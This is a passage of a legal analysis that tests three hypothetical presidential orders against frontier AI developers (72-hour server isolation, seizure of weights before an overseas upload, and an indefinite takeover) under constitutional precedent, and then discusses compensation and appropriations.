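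The government could answer that the FBI left the mail servers with their owners, whereas these officers need to keep a developer off its own machines for three days, which may be more than a warrant allows. But *Little v. Barreme* counts against this answer, because the navy in that case also found the method Congress had authorized too weak and went beyond it.

The emergency justifies the first few hours better than the rest of the three days. If the file is leaving now, officers may have no time to call anyone. Disconnecting the servers stops the copying, and officers can then ask a judge for permission to keep them offline. A president who sought that permission would have a much stronger case than one who relied on inherent power for the full 72 hours. The 1917 act on illegal exports might also support the order, though it is uncertain whether the act applies to a theft.

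Disconnecting the servers fits the goal of keeping the weights from China well, since a disconnected server can't send anything there. The fit would be weaker if the hackers could reach another copy elsewhere, or if the developer agreed to disconnect the servers itself. Disconnection also can't recover whatever the hackers have already copied.

Of the three orders, a court would be most likely to uphold this one without a statute. It would also be least likely to rule on this one in time, because the officers would probably have left before the first hearing.

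### The developer is about to send the weights abroad

Now suppose a developer has agreed to run its newest model in a partner's data center in a third country, so that customers there get faster answers. It plans to upload the weights on Monday. American intelligence learns that a Chinese company maintains part of the site's network and could access the machines. The developer, which has commissioned its own security review, disagrees with that assessment and intends to go ahead. The president sends officers to take the weights from the developer's American servers before the upload.

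The Western Union cable case is again the closest, and *Little* and *Capps* also apply because Congress has already set up export licensing. A court would probably put the seizure in Jackson's third category.

The president would do better to have Commerce send an export letter like the one Secretary Lutnick sent in June. Commerce would have to show that one of the grounds in its rules applies to a partner in a friendly country. Evidence that China can reach the site would help show this, and judges accept findings of that sort.

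The government could object that a letter works only if the developer obeys it. An upload may take less than a day and no one can undo it, so a fine afterward would come too late. This is a good reason to act before Monday. But if the developer received the letter and kept preparing the upload, officers could use the 1917 act, so inherent power would only let the government skip the letter.

Seizing the weights also goes well beyond the government's purpose, which is to stop one upload to one building. If officials blocked the upload, the developer could go on serving Americans from its own servers. If a copy has already reached the partner, seizing the American copies does not affect that copy, and the government would need help from the partner or the country where the site is.

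The answer could get more complicated if the partner were a foreign government. Conner's open questions about the administration's unpublished framework include whether it rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

### The president takes over a company with weak security

In the third scenario, a classified report concludes that a developer could not stop a determined Chinese operation to steal its model weights. Nobody has detected an attack, and the developer has no foreign deal. It has fixed some of the security problems and disputes the others. The president orders the commerce secretary to take over the company and run it until the weights are safe.

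The takeover closely resembles the steel seizure. Truman also put a commerce secretary in charge of private companies for a reason connected to China, with no end date. Truman at least faced a strike in two hours, while this president faces a general risk that might last for years. A court would almost certainly look first to *Youngstown* and probably put the order in the third category. Congress let its general requisition power lapse in 1953, and no law it has passed since allows the government to run a company because its security is poor.

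The president's best argument is that a developer may not notice a theft until long after it happens, so a rule that makes the government wait for an immediate danger could make it wait until the weights are gone. This is a real problem with applying *Mitchell* to files, but the same reasoning would justify taking over every frontier developer, and probably chip designers and drug companies too, for as long as China has capable spies. The trial judge in *Mitchell* warned against this when he told the jury that a remote risk was not enough.

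#### Would the government keep weights safer?

A takeover serves its purpose only if the government would protect the weights better than the company does. The government's advantages include classified networks, staff with security clearances and spies who can warn of an attack. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece that predates the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, argues that companies can't handle hostile states alone. It adds that some experts think commercial products can't protect any internet-connected system from such a state.

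But the government has a poor record of protecting its own files. The same article notes that Chinese hackers had breached the State Department. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, which presumably protects its secrets as well as any agency. Lohn testified that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that would do much of the work, was short of staff after layoffs.

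Moving the weights to a disconnected machine would protect them much better, but the developer could do that without a takeover. It keeps them connected because customers can't use a disconnected model. If the government took over and kept the service running, it would face most of the same security problems.

A takeover could also drive away the people who know how to build the next model. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer, imagines a few senior researchers quitting. The company reorganizes to cover their work, security clearances divide the remaining staff, and customers move to competitors. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. The scenario involves forcing Anthropic to change its models for the military, and staff might react more calmly to guards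 and new locks. Still, people who left would take their know-how with them, and California law lets them join a competitor at once.

New owners would also do little to curb distillation, which the NSA, CISA and FBI described in September as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy for developing AI.

#### What a president could do first

The developer could point to many milder options. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. A president can agree with that without taking ownership of the developer or its weights.

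Intelligence agencies could tell developers who is targeting them under their existing authority. The Cipher Brief article recommends classified briefings for this, along with detailed voluntary guidelines, a lead federal agency for AI security and a center where companies share warnings. Lohn would also have the government demand proof of good security in return for helping developers with energy, permits and relief from regulation.

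Mandatory rules are harder to impose without Congress. Lohn prefers a federal law that applies only to companies rich enough to comply, such as those with at least $500 million in revenue. If that proves impossible, he suggests that CISA might be able to order developers to meet security standards or report breaches, as the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) does for pipelines and railroads. A statute lets the TSA issue such orders, but it is less clear that CISA has the same authority. The companies might not resist a reporting rule very hard, since Anthropic (2026) has itself proposed counting the unauthorized removal of weights as a "critical safety incident."

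*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would go further and put independent examiners inside the companies, much as bank examiners work inside large banks. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposed that a regulator verify developers' security before they train large models. Both plans would give the government far more control than it has now but leave the weights with the developer.

After the June export order took two models offline for 18 days, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argued for having intermediate options. A president who had tried none of them would have trouble persuading a judge that an indefinite takeover was directly related to the danger, though their availability doesn't settle who has the power to seize a company.

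The three orders compare as follows:

| | Intrusion: 72 hours of isolation | Transfer: seizure before an upload | Takeover: indefinite control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest precedent | *Mitchell v. Harmony* | *United States v. Western Union*, with *Little* and *Capps* | *Youngstown* |
| Likely Jackson category | Second, if no existing procedure would work in time | Third | Third |
| What the president could use instead | A warrant, and possibly the 1917 act | An export letter, then the 1917 act if the developer defies it | Threat briefings and conditions on federal help now, a new law for anything mandatory |
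| Best argument for the president | The loss is happening now and is permanent | Nobody can undo an upload | Nobody may notice a theft until it is over |
| Best argument for the developer | A judge could have approved it within hours | Congress has already provided a way to stop exports | The same risk would justify taking over any company with valuable secrets |
| Fit between means and end | Good, if it covers every copy the hackers can reach | Poor, because a ban would do | Poor, because ownership doesn't by itself improve security |

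### Who pays, and with whose money

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Weights probably count as property even though they are only numbers. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the amendment can protect a company's trade secrets as property, and developers guard their weights as trade secrets.

The 72-hour isolation would cost the least. The government might owe the developer compensation for three days without its servers, or nothing. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court said that even temporary access to private land can be a taking, but it made an exception for traditional rights of entry, such as entering to prevent a public disaster. *Caltex* would also support the government's position, although it arose in a declared war.

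The government would normally owe no compensation for an order that only blocked the upload, because the developer would keep its weights and could sell their use elsewhere. If officers seized the weights, the developer could claim compensation unless they acted under the 1917 act, which doesn't provide compensation to owners for goods they forfeit.

The takeover could be very expensive for the government, and two wartime seizures suggest how courts would calculate compensation. The government took over the nation's coal mines in 1943 to end a strike and left the managers in place, as Truman later did with steel. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Court treated this as a real taking and made the government cover one company's loss of $2,241.46. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the army had run an Omaha laundry for more than three years, and the owner's customers had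 gone elsewhere. The Court held that the government owed some compensation for the lost customers as well as rent for the building. A frontier developer could lose customers much faster than a laundry, and each one might be worth millions of dollars.

Only Congress can provide the money, because Article I forbids taking anything out of the Treasury without an appropriation. Justice Douglas based his objection to the steel seizure on Congress's control of funds, but part of his argument is weaker now. In 1956 Congress created a permanent fund to pay court judgments against the government, and in 1977 it removed the limit on how much the fund could pay on a single judgment, so a developer that won its case could probably collect without a new vote in Congress. But the fund does not authorize seizing companies, and Congress could exclude claims arising from a seizure.

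That fund also pays only for judgments and settlements, not for running the company in the meantime. Frontier developers owe billions or tens of billions of dollars on contracts for computing power, according to jhallard, and they signed those contracts expecting to raise more money from investors. The steel mills had customers who kept buying steel, but if investors and customers left a developer the government had taken over, the president would soon need Congress to appropriate money to keep it going.

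After a 72-hour order, a developer might convince a court that the president had no power to take its servers and still have no certain way to make the government pay for the three days. In *Youngstown*, Justice Black noted that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover compensation for property that officials had taken unlawfully. This was one reason the Court let the steel companies seek an order against the seizure at once instead of making them wait to sue for money. Later rulings have made compensation easier to recover when officials act within their general duties but break some law in doing so. A seizure that rests on inherent power alone would be a harder case, because no statute would have given officials such a duty.
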